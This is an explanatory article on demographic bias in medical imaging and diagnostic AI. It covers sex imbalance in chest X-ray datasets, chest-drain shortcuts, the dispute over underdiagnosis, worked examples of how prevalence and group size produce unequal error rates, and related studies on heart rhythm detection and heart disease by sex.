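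*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) trained neural networks on sets of X-rays from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. The images came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. The male and female sets had the same number of images of each disease, so the experiment changed group size without changing prevalence. It was repeated 20 times with different random splits of the data.

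Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set made up entirely of that sex. Replacing half of the women in an all-female training set with men therefore did not measurably worsen performance for women, which suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs to diagnose women from images of men. The researchers found the same tendency with two other network designs and in CheXpert.

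These results show that group-size imbalance can harm the smaller group even when prevalence is equal, but not that it is the only cause of the gap. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that, for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung, which makes it collapse) and thickening of the lung's lining, models trained only on women still did worse on women than on men. This made anatomy a plausible cause.

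### Gaps that reverse from one data set to another

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested that suspicion on the NIH collection and CheXpert. The researchers used only one X-ray per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. Where they could, they chose an image labelled with the disease, because the software that produced the labels often seemed to mark ill patients as healthy. They trained a separate model for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and tested it on equal numbers of men and women. Unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, they let disease prevalence differ between the sexes as it did in the data.

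If the mix of men and women in the training data were the only cause of the gap, models should do better on the sex they were trained on. For most combinations of disease and data set, that didn't happen. In the NIH data, models detected pneumothorax better in men whatever the share of women in training, while in CheXpert they detected it better in women.

The researchers then cut off the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on each data set and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever data set the model was trained on. This suggests that the large gaps came from the NIH test images or their labels.

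The reversal counts against anatomy because women have breasts in both data sets. One can think of the gap as a sum:

gap between the sexes = effect of anatomy + effect of the data set

Suppose that breast tissue lowers the AUROC for women by 2 points in every data set. If women are 3 points behind men in one data set and 3 points ahead in another, something else must have lowered women's relative score by 1 point in the first and raised it by 5 in the second. The reversal means that something other than anatomy has a larger effect in at least one of the data sets, though anatomy may still have some effect. This reasoning assumes that anatomy has the same effect in both data sets, which might be false if the patients differed in age or build.

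Cropping is weaker evidence, because it also removes the lower part of the lungs and leaves every other anatomical difference in place. In their abstract, Weng and colleagues call dataset-specific factors "the main drivers" of the gaps, but in their discussion they write only that biological differences "may not be the main driver", which fits the evidence better.

A year later, some of the same researchers found a likely cause. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of images on which the models did especially badly. Many patients with pneumothorax have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and the drain is visible on the X-ray. The models gave higher risks to patients with drains, whether or not they had a pneumothorax, which means the models were partly detecting the treatment.

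Drains are not equally common in men and women, and the difference varies between the data sets:

| Share of patients with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In the NIH data, a larger share of ill men than ill women have a drain, which makes the men's disease easier to detect. In CheXpert, drains are more common in healthy men than in healthy women, so the men are easier to mistake for ill. A model that used only drains to detect disease would have an AUROC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert. Weng and colleagues found a gap in the same direction there, so drains could explain why the gap reverses between the two datasets.

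Olesen and colleagues checked this by choosing CheXpert test patients so that drains were equally common in both sexes. The gap was significant in the ordinary test set but not in the balanced one. The check is limited because people labelled drains in only 972 of the CheXpert images, and a gap can be real without being statistically significant. Still, drains are a better explanation than breast shadows. The researchers suspect that heart monitor wires provide a similar shortcut for detecting atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung.

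This is clearly a flaw by Jones and colleagues' test, because a doctor would mostly want the model's help before a patient is diagnosed, when there would be no drain to see.

Newer models perform about equally well on average for men and women. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.809 for men and 0.806 for women on 25,595 NIH test images, and a sharper version of the model narrowed the gap to 0.001. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.86 for men and 0.85 for women. An average over many diseases can hide gaps that favor men for some diseases and women for others, as the earlier results show. But it is hard to argue from these figures that female anatomy is a serious obstacle to reading chest X-rays in general.

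Age and race may matter more than sex. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) measured gaps in CheXpert with the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. The gap was 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. Because positive predictive value depends on prevalence, some of these gaps could exist even if the model ranked patients equally well in every group. Prevalence is unlikely to explain the gap by sex, since it was similar in men and women.

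### The dispute over underdiagnosis

A labelling flaw is harder to investigate, because the labels used to test a model may be wrong in the same way as the labels used to train it. This problem was central to a dispute that began with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, in which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on 707,626 X-rays from three collections. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model labels "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows no disease. It equals one minus the sensitivity.

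In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Healthy patients in the same groups were less likely to be called ill by mistake. The researchers argued that noise alone would have raised both kinds of error, so this pattern was consistent only with selective underdiagnosis.

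Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in prevalence could produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women, the figures were 9% and 21%. A model that learns this difference will predict "no finding" more readily for younger patients. With one threshold for everyone, it will miss a larger share of ill younger patients and raise fewer false alarms about healthy ones.

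The running example supports them. At a threshold of 50%, the best possible rule misses more ill people in group B than in group A and raises fewer false alarms, for 0.7% of healthy people compared with 4.5%. No doctor in the example has underdiagnosed anyone, so the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as a sign of selective underdiagnosis can arise from accurate data and a shared threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) studies the effects of a shared threshold across 133 models.

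Bernhardt and colleagues' second objection concerns the test data. Suppose 100 women are ill, but doctors have recorded 25 of them as healthy. A model that copies the doctors finds only the other 75 and seems perfect, while a model that finds all 100 seems to raise 25 false alarms. When the training and test labels come from the same flawed records, the test can make an unfair model look fair and a fair one unfair. Reading the measured gaps as underdiagnosis by the model assumes that the test labels are correct. But then the training labels, which come from the same records, must be correct too, and the model can't have learned underdiagnosis from them.

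They also noted that the software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports was not very reliable for "no finding". Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also criticised the study, in a paper titled *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

*Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), reports that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agreed with several of the points, including those about prevalence and labelling software. But they maintained that the data sets contain biases that developers must deal with before doctors use such models.

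The critics are right that researchers can't determine the cause of the errors from the error rates, but the critics don't suggest that the models are fair. An ill woman whom the model labels healthy may go without treatment, whatever caused the error. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Bernhardt and colleagues think that developers can correct for differences in prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, whereas mislabelled images probably need new labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned that separate thresholds are hard to set for small groups, and that people may not describe their own race consistently.

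The original study also contained a reversal like the one Weng and colleagues found. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and that the NIH hospital is unusual because it admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying.

The same pattern appears in a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, found that the model's underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis. Since age strongly affects how many people are ill, this result is open to the same objection as the 2021 result.

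### Matching the patients and planting errors

One way to narrow down the cause is to resample the test set, choosing patients so that the groups match in characteristics such as age or disease. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explored this for race and sex in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

Suppose a model finds 90% of patients with fluid around the lungs and 50% of those with a lung lesion, whether they are men or women. If 80% of the ill men and 50% of the ill women have fluid, and the rest have lesions, the model finds 82% of the ill men but only 70% of the ill women. The gap disappears when the men and women in the test set have the same mix of diseases.

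Resampling the test set doesn't change what a model has already learned. Changing the ratio of ill to healthy people leaves sensitivity as it was. If a model predicts lower risks for women because fewer women were ill in the training data, it will still do so on the resampled set. Any incorrect labels will also remain incorrect.

Researchers can study the effects of wrong labels by introducing them deliberately. Jones and Glocker took eleven combinations of a data set and a patient characteristic, such as sex in MIMIC-CXR, and relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. They trained models on the altered labels, tested them on the original ones, and compared the results with those of models trained on unaltered labels.

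The damage depended on how easily a model could identify a patient's group from an image. Sex was easy to identify in chest X-rays (an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99) but hard in one set of skin images (0.72) and in photographs of the retina (0.64). Where the AUROC was below 0.9, the planted errors caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the more recognisable the mislabelled group was, the more accuracy tended to fall for that group.

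The reason is that a model's prediction is an average over the groups to which the patient might belong:

risk given the image = (risk if in A × probability of A) + (risk if in B × probability of B)

In the running example, about 87% of people with a score of 2 belong to group A, so the score-only model gives everyone with that score a probability of 0.87 × 65% + 0.13 × 28%, or 60%. If an image reveals a patient's group, the weight for that group is close to 1, and the model can apply a separate rule to each group. It can then use a real difference in prevalence, but it can also reproduce doctors' mistakes about one group. If the image reveals little about the group, correct labels from the other group reduce the effect of those mistakes.

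*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that models trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs also picked up information about patients' age, race and sex. So if doctors had underdiagnosed women in the chest X-ray collections, a model could have learned to do the same, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues feared. Checking the labels for such underdiagnosis would require radiologists to reread the images, or records of what later happened to the patients.

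## How imbalance leads to unequal error rates

A model can miss a much larger share of the ill people in one group than in another, even when every label is correct and the difference in prevalence is real. Part of that gap comes from prevalence and the mix of patients, and would remain with unlimited data. Another part comes from having few ill patients in the training data, and shrinks as developers collect data from more of them.

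### One risk threshold, two test scores

In the running example, the disease raises test scores by the same amount in both groups. Yet at a decision threshold of 50%, the best possible model finds 62% of the ill people in group A and only 32% in group B. The reason lies in Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of illness given the score = odds of illness in the group × likelihood ratio

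The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a score is among ill people as among healthy people. For the two bell curves in the example, it equals e<sup>2*s* − 2</sup> at a score of *s*. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of illness = ln(odds in the group) + 2*s* − 2

A risk of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and so log-odds of 0. The score at which a person reaches that risk is therefore

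*s* = 1 − ½ ln(odds in the group)

The odds of illness are 1 to 4 in group A, which gives a cutoff score of 1.69, and 1 to 19 in group B, which gives 2.47. A person from group B needs a higher score because their risk before the test is lower. Ill people's scores are centred on 2 in both groups, so 62% of ill people in group A score above their group's cutoff, but only 32% in group B do. Healthy people's scores are centred on 0, so 4.5% of healthy people in group A and 0.7% in group B score above the cutoff.

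A model that isn't given the patient's group starts from the odds in the whole population, 17 to 83. It estimates a 50% risk at a score of 1.79 for every patient.

| | Score needed | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Ill people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the group: A | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% | 607 | 289 |
| Model that knows the group: B | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 68 | 13 |
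| Score-only model: A | 1.79 | 58% | 3.7% | 669 | 234 |
| Score-only model: B | 1.79 | 58% | 3.7% | 42 | 69 |

The AUROC does not show any of this. It is 0.92 in all four rows because, within each group, both models rank people by their test scores. The difference between a random ill person's score and a random healthy person's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the ill person scores higher 92% of the time.

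The model that uses group membership makes 977 mistakes in total, and the score-only model makes 1,014. But in group B, the score-only model detects 26 more of the 100 ill people. It also produces 56 more false alarms in that group, and fewer than half of the people it classifies as positive there are ill. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

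A lower threshold narrows the gap in sensitivity but doesn't close it. At a threshold of 10%, the model that uses group membership detects 92% of the ill people in group A and 73% in group B, with false positive rates of 28% and 8%. The required scores for the two groups differ by 0.78 at every threshold. This difference is half the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness in group A divided by the odds in group B (here 19/4, or 4.75).

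A better test narrows the gap in sensitivity more. If the disease raised scores by 4 points instead of 2, the likelihood ratio would rise twice as fast, and the distance between the required scores would halve. At a threshold of 50%, sensitivity would be 95% in group A and 90% in group B. Prevalence matters most when the test is uninformative, because the predicted risk then depends more on the starting risk.

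### Why accurate risks give unequal error rates

The pattern in the running example applies more widely. If a model's predicted risks are calibrated within a group, their average must equal the group's prevalence. Two groups with prevalences of 20% and 5% must therefore have different distributions of predicted risk, whatever inputs the model uses. As a result, the share of ill people above any single threshold will usually differ between the groups.

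*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. A shared threshold applies the same standard to everyone at the margin, meaning people whose risk is close to the threshold. But sensitivity and the false positive rate also include people far from the margin, so they depend on how many people in each group are at high or low risk. With the threshold and the AUROC held fixed, the false positive rate rises with prevalence. A higher false positive rate in one group could therefore mean that the group faces a lower threshold, or only that more of its members have the condition.

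The paper's data come from criminal justice in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. A model predicted these rearrests about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. But at a threshold of 25%, its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by merging people at low and high risk and giving them the average risk. The false positive rates became equal when the AUROC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

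So unequal error rates alone do not show whether a model recognises the condition equally well in each group. The argument also depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate, but rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, just as a diagnosis in a hospital's records is an imperfect measure of disease.

Developers who use standard training will tend to get calibrated risks, and hence unequal error rates, without aiming for either. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a limit on how badly calibrated a model can be for a group:

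calibration gap in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess loss / (*c* × group's share of patients))

The calibration gap is the average distance between the predicted risks and the observed frequencies. The excess loss is the model's average loss minus that of the best possible model that knows the group, and the constant *c* depends on the loss function. As training lowers the loss, the calibration gap must shrink. Liu and colleagues also prove that when prevalence differs between groups, a model with a small excess loss must give different average risks to ill people in different groups, or to healthy people in different groups.

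This result does not apply to the score-only model because its excess loss never reaches zero. The model detects the same share of ill people in both groups only because its risk estimates are wrong in both.

Leaving the group out of the data doesn't guarantee that a model will behave like the score-only model, because other measurements can reveal the group, as chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex. In experiments on census records and the Broward County data, Liu and colleagues found that standard training produced nearly calibrated risks even for groups the model had no direct information about.

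### When the disease looks different in each group

So far the score-only model has had equal error rates, because ill people's scores follow the same curve in both groups. In practice a disease may present differently in each group, and then a model that isn't given the patient's group can have a large gap in sensitivity between them. Ma and colleagues prove two theorems about how such a gap arises, one for prevalence imbalance and one for group-size imbalance.

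An invented variation on the running example shows the mechanism. The groups and prevalences stay the same, but the test is replaced by a rash and a swelling, which never occur together. Among ill people, the rash appears in 80% of group A and 30% of group B, and the swelling appears in 1% of group A and 50% of group B. Among healthy people in either group, 1% have the rash and 1% have the swelling.

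| | Rash | Swelling | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 1,280 | 16 | 304 |
| Ill, group B | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy, group A | 64 | 64 | 6,272 |
| Healthy, group B | 19 | 19 | 1,862 |
| Share who are ill | 94% | 44% | 4% |

A model that uses only the signs classifies people with the rash as positive and everyone else as negative, because only 44% of people with the swelling are ill. It finds 80% of the ill people in group A and 30% in group B. A model that also used group membership would classify people with the swelling as positive in group B, where their risk is 72%, but not in group A, where it is 20%. It would find 80% of the ill people in both groups. Using group membership therefore closes the gap here, although it created the gap in the running example.

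This calculation doesn't depend on sample size. With ten million people instead of ten thousand, 44% of those with the swelling would still be ill, and the model would still classify everyone with the swelling as negative. Ma and colleagues state their theorems for the best possible model without group information, which is in effect trained on the whole population, so the gaps they describe would remain even with unlimited data.

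#### Prevalence imbalance

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Ma and colleagues compare the real population with an imaginary one in which group B has as much disease as group A. They get there by adding ill people to group B and leaving the other three cells alone. In the example, group B's 100 ill people become 475, which multiplies their number by the odds ratio of 4.75. For people with features *x* (such as the swelling), the number of healthy people stays the same while the number of ill people grows, so the log-odds of illness rise by

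ln(1 + (OR − 1) × ω<sub>B</sub>(*x*))

Here OR is the odds ratio, and ω<sub>B</sub>(*x*) is the proportion of ill people with features *x* who belong to group B. The log-odds don't change if these ill people all come from group A, and rise by ln(OR) if they all come from group B.

Group B supplies 50 of the 66 ill people with the swelling, or 76%, so the log-odds of illness for people with the swelling rise by 1.35. Their risk goes from 44% to 75%, and the model now classifies them as positive. For the rash, group B supplies only 2% of the ill people, and the log-odds rise by 0.08. In the imaginary population, the model detects 81% of the ill people in group A and 80% in group B. Group B's low prevalence was therefore enough to widen the gap between the groups from 1 percentage point to 50.

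The theorem gives a minimum size for the gap in sensitivity:

gap ≥ (κ × *m* / (ω<sub>A</sub> × ω<sub>B</sub>)) × ln(1 + (OR − 1)(ω<sub>B</sub> + κ))

In this formula ω<sub>A</sub> and ω<sub>B</sub>, without the (*x*), are the groups' shares of all ill people, here 94% and 6%. The other two constants carry the main conditions. Among ill people whose risk lies just below 50%, group B's share must exceed its overall share by at least κ, which has to be greater than zero. There must also be enough ill people in that range, and *m* is a minimum for how densely they fill it. Finally, after the prevalences have been made equal, the model must find at least as large a share of ill people in group A as in group B. (The swelling meets the conditions on group B's share and on the direction of the gap. The formula itself needs risks that vary smoothly, not three lumps.)

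The running example doesn't meet the condition on κ. Ill people's scores follow the same curve in both groups, so group B makes up 6% of the ill people at every score, and both κ and the guaranteed gap are zero. Raising group B's prevalence to 20% would still move the score-only model's boundary from 1.79 to 1.69, but sensitivity would rise from 58% to 62% in both groups. A difference in prevalence shifts the boundary of a score-only model, but the shift hurts one group more only if that group's ill people are concentrated where the boundary moves.

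#### Group-size imbalance

In the second theorem, Ma and colleagues keep each group's prevalence and features fixed and change only the groups' shares of the population. As group B's share grows, the log-odds for people with features *x* rise if those features mean a higher risk in group B than in group A, and fall if they mean a lower one. This is because a model without group information averages the two groups' risks, and the average moves towards group B's risk as its share grows.

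People with the swelling have a 72% risk of being ill in group B and a 20% risk in group A, so their average risk rises as group B's share of the population grows. With 5,000 people from each group and the original prevalences, 61% of people with the swelling are ill, and the model calls them positive. It starts doing so when group B reaches about 28% of the population. The model misses 70% of group B's ill people when the group's share is 27%, but only 20% when it is 29%, though the disease and the patients are the same.

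The theorem's minimum gap grows in proportion to α − ½, where α is group A's share:

gap ≥ (κ × *m* × *c*′ / (ω<sub>A</sub> × ω<sub>B</sub>)) × (α − ½)

It needs the earlier conditions, adapted to the new comparison, and one more. The additional condition is that, just below the boundary, the log-odds must rise at a rate of at least *c*′ > 0 as group B's share grows. The features found there must therefore indicate a higher risk in group B than in group A. Ma and colleagues point out that a low prevalence in group B works against this, because it lowers the risk associated with any feature in that group. To offset the low prevalence, the features must be much more typical of the disease in group B, as the swelling is.

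The running example also fails this condition. Any given score means a lower risk in group B, so enlarging group B raises the score that the score-only model requires for a positive prediction. With equal groups, the overall prevalence drops to 12.5%, the required score rises to 1.97, and sensitivity falls from 58% to 51% in both groups. A developer who recruited more people from group B to improve detection in that group would therefore detect a smaller share of its ill members.

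#### What happens in simulations

The theorems establish when a gap must exist but not how large it will be in practice, since nobody can read κ or *m* directly from a typical data set. Ma and colleagues therefore simulated people with 15 measurements each, drawn from distributions that differed between the groups, and trained logistic regression models with a 50% threshold.

Lowering the number of ill people in group B at first widened the gap in sensitivity between the groups. Under extreme imbalance the gap shrank again because the model had begun to miss most ill people in both groups, so a small gap can accompany poor performance for everyone. Shrinking group B instead, with half of each group ill, generally widened the gap but barely changed overall performance, so a developer who looked only at the overall figures would not have noticed the gap.

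They also combined the two imbalances, with a prevalence of 40% among 5,000 people in group A and 25% among 4,000 in group B. These differences are milder than those in the running example, yet the average gap over 200 runs was 28 percentage points. Ma and colleagues then added synthetic patients to reduce such gaps, but noted that even equal numbers in all four cells may not remove them.

These data are artificial, and the researchers chose features that differ between the groups. The simulations confirm that the mechanism can be strong, but only with data on each disease can we tell how often real diseases meet the conditions.

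### Too few ill patients to learn from

Sampling noise adds to these effects. If the test data include few ill people from group B, researchers can measure the model's sensitivity for that group only imprecisely. Having few of them in the training data also makes the model itself vary more from one training sample to the next.

Suppose a developer knows the shape of both score curves and only has to estimate the odds of illness in each group. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is √(1/number of ill people + 1/number of healthy people). This is 0.03 for group A and 0.10 for group B, and nearly all of group B's uncertainty comes from having only 100 ill people. The standard error of the required score is half as large, so the model's true sensitivity typically varies by about half a percentage point in group A and two percentage points in group B.

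This is harmless with 10,000 people. With 1,000, group B would have about 10 ill people, and the model's sensitivity for the group could easily fall anywhere between 20% and 40%, depending on who was in the sample. The developer could not tell where in that range the model fell, because a test set of the same size would also have too few ill people from group B to measure sensitivity precisely.

A real model has far more to learn than one number per group. In Ma and colleagues' version of their theorems for finite samples, an error term reduces the guaranteed gap. This term grows with the number of adjustable values in the model and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. More data therefore removes doubt about whether the gap exists, but doesn't remove the guaranteed gap itself. The limit that Liu and colleagues prove for calibration also depends on the square root of the group's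 share. Group A is four times as large as group B, so the limit is twice as loose for group B.

Noise and prevalence tend to affect error rates and AUROC differently. A model that has learned poorly what a disease looks like in one group will rank that group's patients badly, which lowers its AUROC for the group. A difference in prevalence can move a group's risks up or down together, which changes the error rates at a shared threshold without changing the AUROC. Comparing error rates and AUROC can therefore help narrow down the cause, although a disease that is harder to see in one group will also lower the AUROC.

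### Ranking and error rates in 133 models

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), makes that comparison on a large scale. The researchers took 13 publicly available image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a logistic regression on those numbers for each disease or finding. This gave 133 models: 117 for chest X-rays, 8 for skin images and 8 for detecting glaucoma in retinal images. The researchers used 702,206 images from ten public collections.

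Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of the positive images in a validation set. For each measure, the researchers took the difference between the best and the worst group. Chance alone would produce some difference even if the model worked equally well for everyone, so they resampled patients 1,000 times to estimate how large that difference would be.

Two hospitals had recorded patients' race, those behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The results for the 117 chest X-ray models were:

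| Differences between race groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Difference expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, the same race group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, when about 29 would be expected by chance. Among patients under 40 at that hospital, the median false positive rate was 13% and the median sensitivity 50% for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% and 70% for white patients. The tendency was weaker in CheXpert, where the same group had the lowest rates on both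 measures in 48 models, when 39 would be expected by chance.

A difference in prevalence would produce this sort of pattern. If one applied the same recipe to the running example, choosing the risk threshold at which the model that knows the group finds 80% of all ill people, it would find 82% in group A and 55% in group B. The false positive rates would be 14% and 3%, with an AUROC of 0.92 in both. (The researchers also weighted the training images so that positive and negative ones counted equally overall. In the running example, that would add the same amount to everyone's log-odds and leave the difference between the groups in place.)

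But the study can't show that prevalence is the cause, because the researchers neither varied it nor matched the groups on it. Anything that raises or lowers one group's scores as a whole could produce the same result, including differences in how hospitals take the images, how severe the patients' illnesses are, or how doctors label the images. Lotfinia and colleagues say that a significant difference does not identify its cause. They did rule out some simple explanations. Among patients of similar age whose X-rays had been taken from the same direction in the same hospital, the race difference in false positive rate was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. Testing prevalence directly would require changing the share of ill patients in one group's training data while holding everything else fixed.

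The lack of a significant difference in AUROC is also weaker evidence of equal performance than it seems. In MIMIC-CXR, the median difference was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance, and it would typically have needed to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many models. A real difference of several points could therefore have gone undetected. Small numbers of positive images in some groups may also explain why no difference in sensitivity was significant, even though the medians for patients under 40 were 20 points apart.

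Counting images instead of patients can also make error rates appear to differ between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels at random, so that any difference was due to chance. Treating every image as independent still gave a statistically significant difference in false positive rate 52% of the time, while resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%. Pooling the hospitals was also misleading. With all hospitals combined, 40 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital. The race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

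Balancing the groups at an early stage of training made no clear difference. The researchers trained some encoders on equal numbers of images from each race group and others on the natural mix. The median difference in false positive rate within hospitals was 10 points with the balanced encoders and 9 with the others. It was also 9 points with an untrained encoder that had random settings. This suggests that the encoders' training was not the source of the gap. However, the researchers always fitted the final logistic regression to the natural mix of patients, so the experiment doesn't show what balancing that step would do.

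Race and sex gave similar results, but age did not. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate did in 116. Many of the models were therefore also better at telling ill patients from healthy ones in some age groups than in others, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

### Varying the mix of patients in a heart rhythm test

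In *Investigation of the Impact of Demographic Imbalance in the Training Data*, Aston, Krishnadas and colleagues (2026) at the UK's National Physical Laboratory changed the training data themselves. They trained models to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from 30-second pulse recordings. The recordings came from intensive care patients and were made with the kind of light sensor found in smartwatches.

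They varied one characteristic at a time and tested every model on a separate, balanced set of recordings:

| Characteristic | Training sets | Recordings in each | Test recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Age | 46–60, 61–75, 76–90, or an equal mix | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Ethnicity | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or an equal mix | 4,000 | 4,000 |
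| Body mass index | Healthy, overweight, obese, severely obese, or an equal mix | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Half of the recordings in every set showed atrial fibrillation, so the experiment tested the effect of a group's share of the data, not the effect of prevalence. In the original collection, 8.9% of the usable recordings from white patients showed atrial fibrillation, compared with 2.5% of those from Hispanic patients. The researchers removed this difference when they selected the recordings.

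The effect of the mix of men and women depended on the method. A neural network that worked on the raw signal was most accurate for each sex when it was trained on data from that sex. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), which used 13 measurements such as the variation between heartbeats, performed almost equally well whatever the share of women in its training data. Its calibration error was lowest, at 2.4 percentage points, with equal numbers of men and women, and rose only to 3.3 with women alone and 3.4 with men alone. A third method, a neural network that used the frequencies in the signal, fell in between. The same imbalance can therefore harm one model and barely affect another, perhaps because the raw signal contains differences between the sexes that the 13 measurements leave out.

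For ethnicity, one might expect each group to do best with a model trained on its own members. That was true only for white patients. The random forest trained on white patients was also the most accurate for Black and Hispanic patients, and the one trained on Hispanic patients did no better than guessing on the mixed test set. The calibration errors were just as uneven:

| Training data | Calibration error of the random forest |
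|---|---|
| White | 4.0 points |
| Equal mix | 5.5 points |
| Black | 17.6 points |
| Asian | 18.6 points |
| Hispanic | 34.2 points |

Aston and colleagues suggest that skin pigment may be the cause, because melanin absorbs light and weakens the signal. That could explain why a model works less well for patients with darker skin, but it doesn't explain why training on Hispanic patients gave worse results for Hispanic patients than training on white patients did.

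A shortage of ill people explains this better. The collection held 186,907 usable recordings of atrial fibrillation from white patients and 2,608 from Hispanic patients. The researchers needed 2,500 from each group, so they used nearly all of the Hispanic recordings, and in two of the five subsets these came from a single person. Each training set had the same number of recordings, but the Hispanic set had far less variety, and a model trained on a few people can learn their peculiarities instead of the disease. Accordingly, the frequency-based models trained on Hispanic patients gave inconsistent results on Asian patients, with an accuracy of about 60% and a standard deviation of about 40 points between versions.

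The results for body mass index are harder to use. On the separate test set, the random forest was right about half the time almost regardless of its training data, which is no better than chance when half of the recordings show the disease. The frequency-based network was about 80% accurate overall, and this changed little with the mix of patients in the training data, but its accuracy dropped to about 70% for severely obese patients. Training on severely obese patients did not improve their results, so a shortage of them in the training data was probably not the main cause of the lower accuracy.

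## Sex and heart disease data

Men develop coronary heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart muscle, more often than women and about ten years earlier. An accurate sample of middle-aged heart patients should therefore contain more men than women. But the best-known training sets also reflect which patients doctors sent for tests and which hospitals supplied the records. In one popular compilation, 90% of the ill patients are men, a larger share than biological differences seem to explain.

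### How heart disease differs between the sexes

The table gives US figures from the American Heart Association's *Sex, Race, Ethnicity & Cardiovascular Diseases in the United States* (2026). The ages in the last row come from its *2026 Heart Disease and Stroke Statistics Update Fact Sheet At-a-Glance* (2026) and are based on data from 2005 to 2014.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with coronary heart disease | 6.9% | 3.7% |
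| Adults who have had a heart attack | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Adults with heart failure | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Deaths from coronary heart disease per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | 113.5 | 56.8 |
| Average age at first heart attack | 65.6 | 72.0 |

The first three rows come from a national survey that mostly counts disease people know they have. If doctors miss more disease in women, the survey will overstate the difference.

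Studies that follow healthy people for decades find a similar gap. The CARDIA study enrolled more than 5,100 Black and white Americans aged 18 to 30 in the mid-1980s and followed them through 2020. By age 50, 2.5% of the men and 0.9% of the women had coronary heart disease, according to ConsultantLive's *Men at risk of coronary heart disease development 10 years before women*. Women reached 2% about ten years after men. Northwestern University's *Men's heart attack risk climbs by mid-30s, years before women* (2026) reports a seven-year delay for all cardiovascular disease, including stroke and heart failure.

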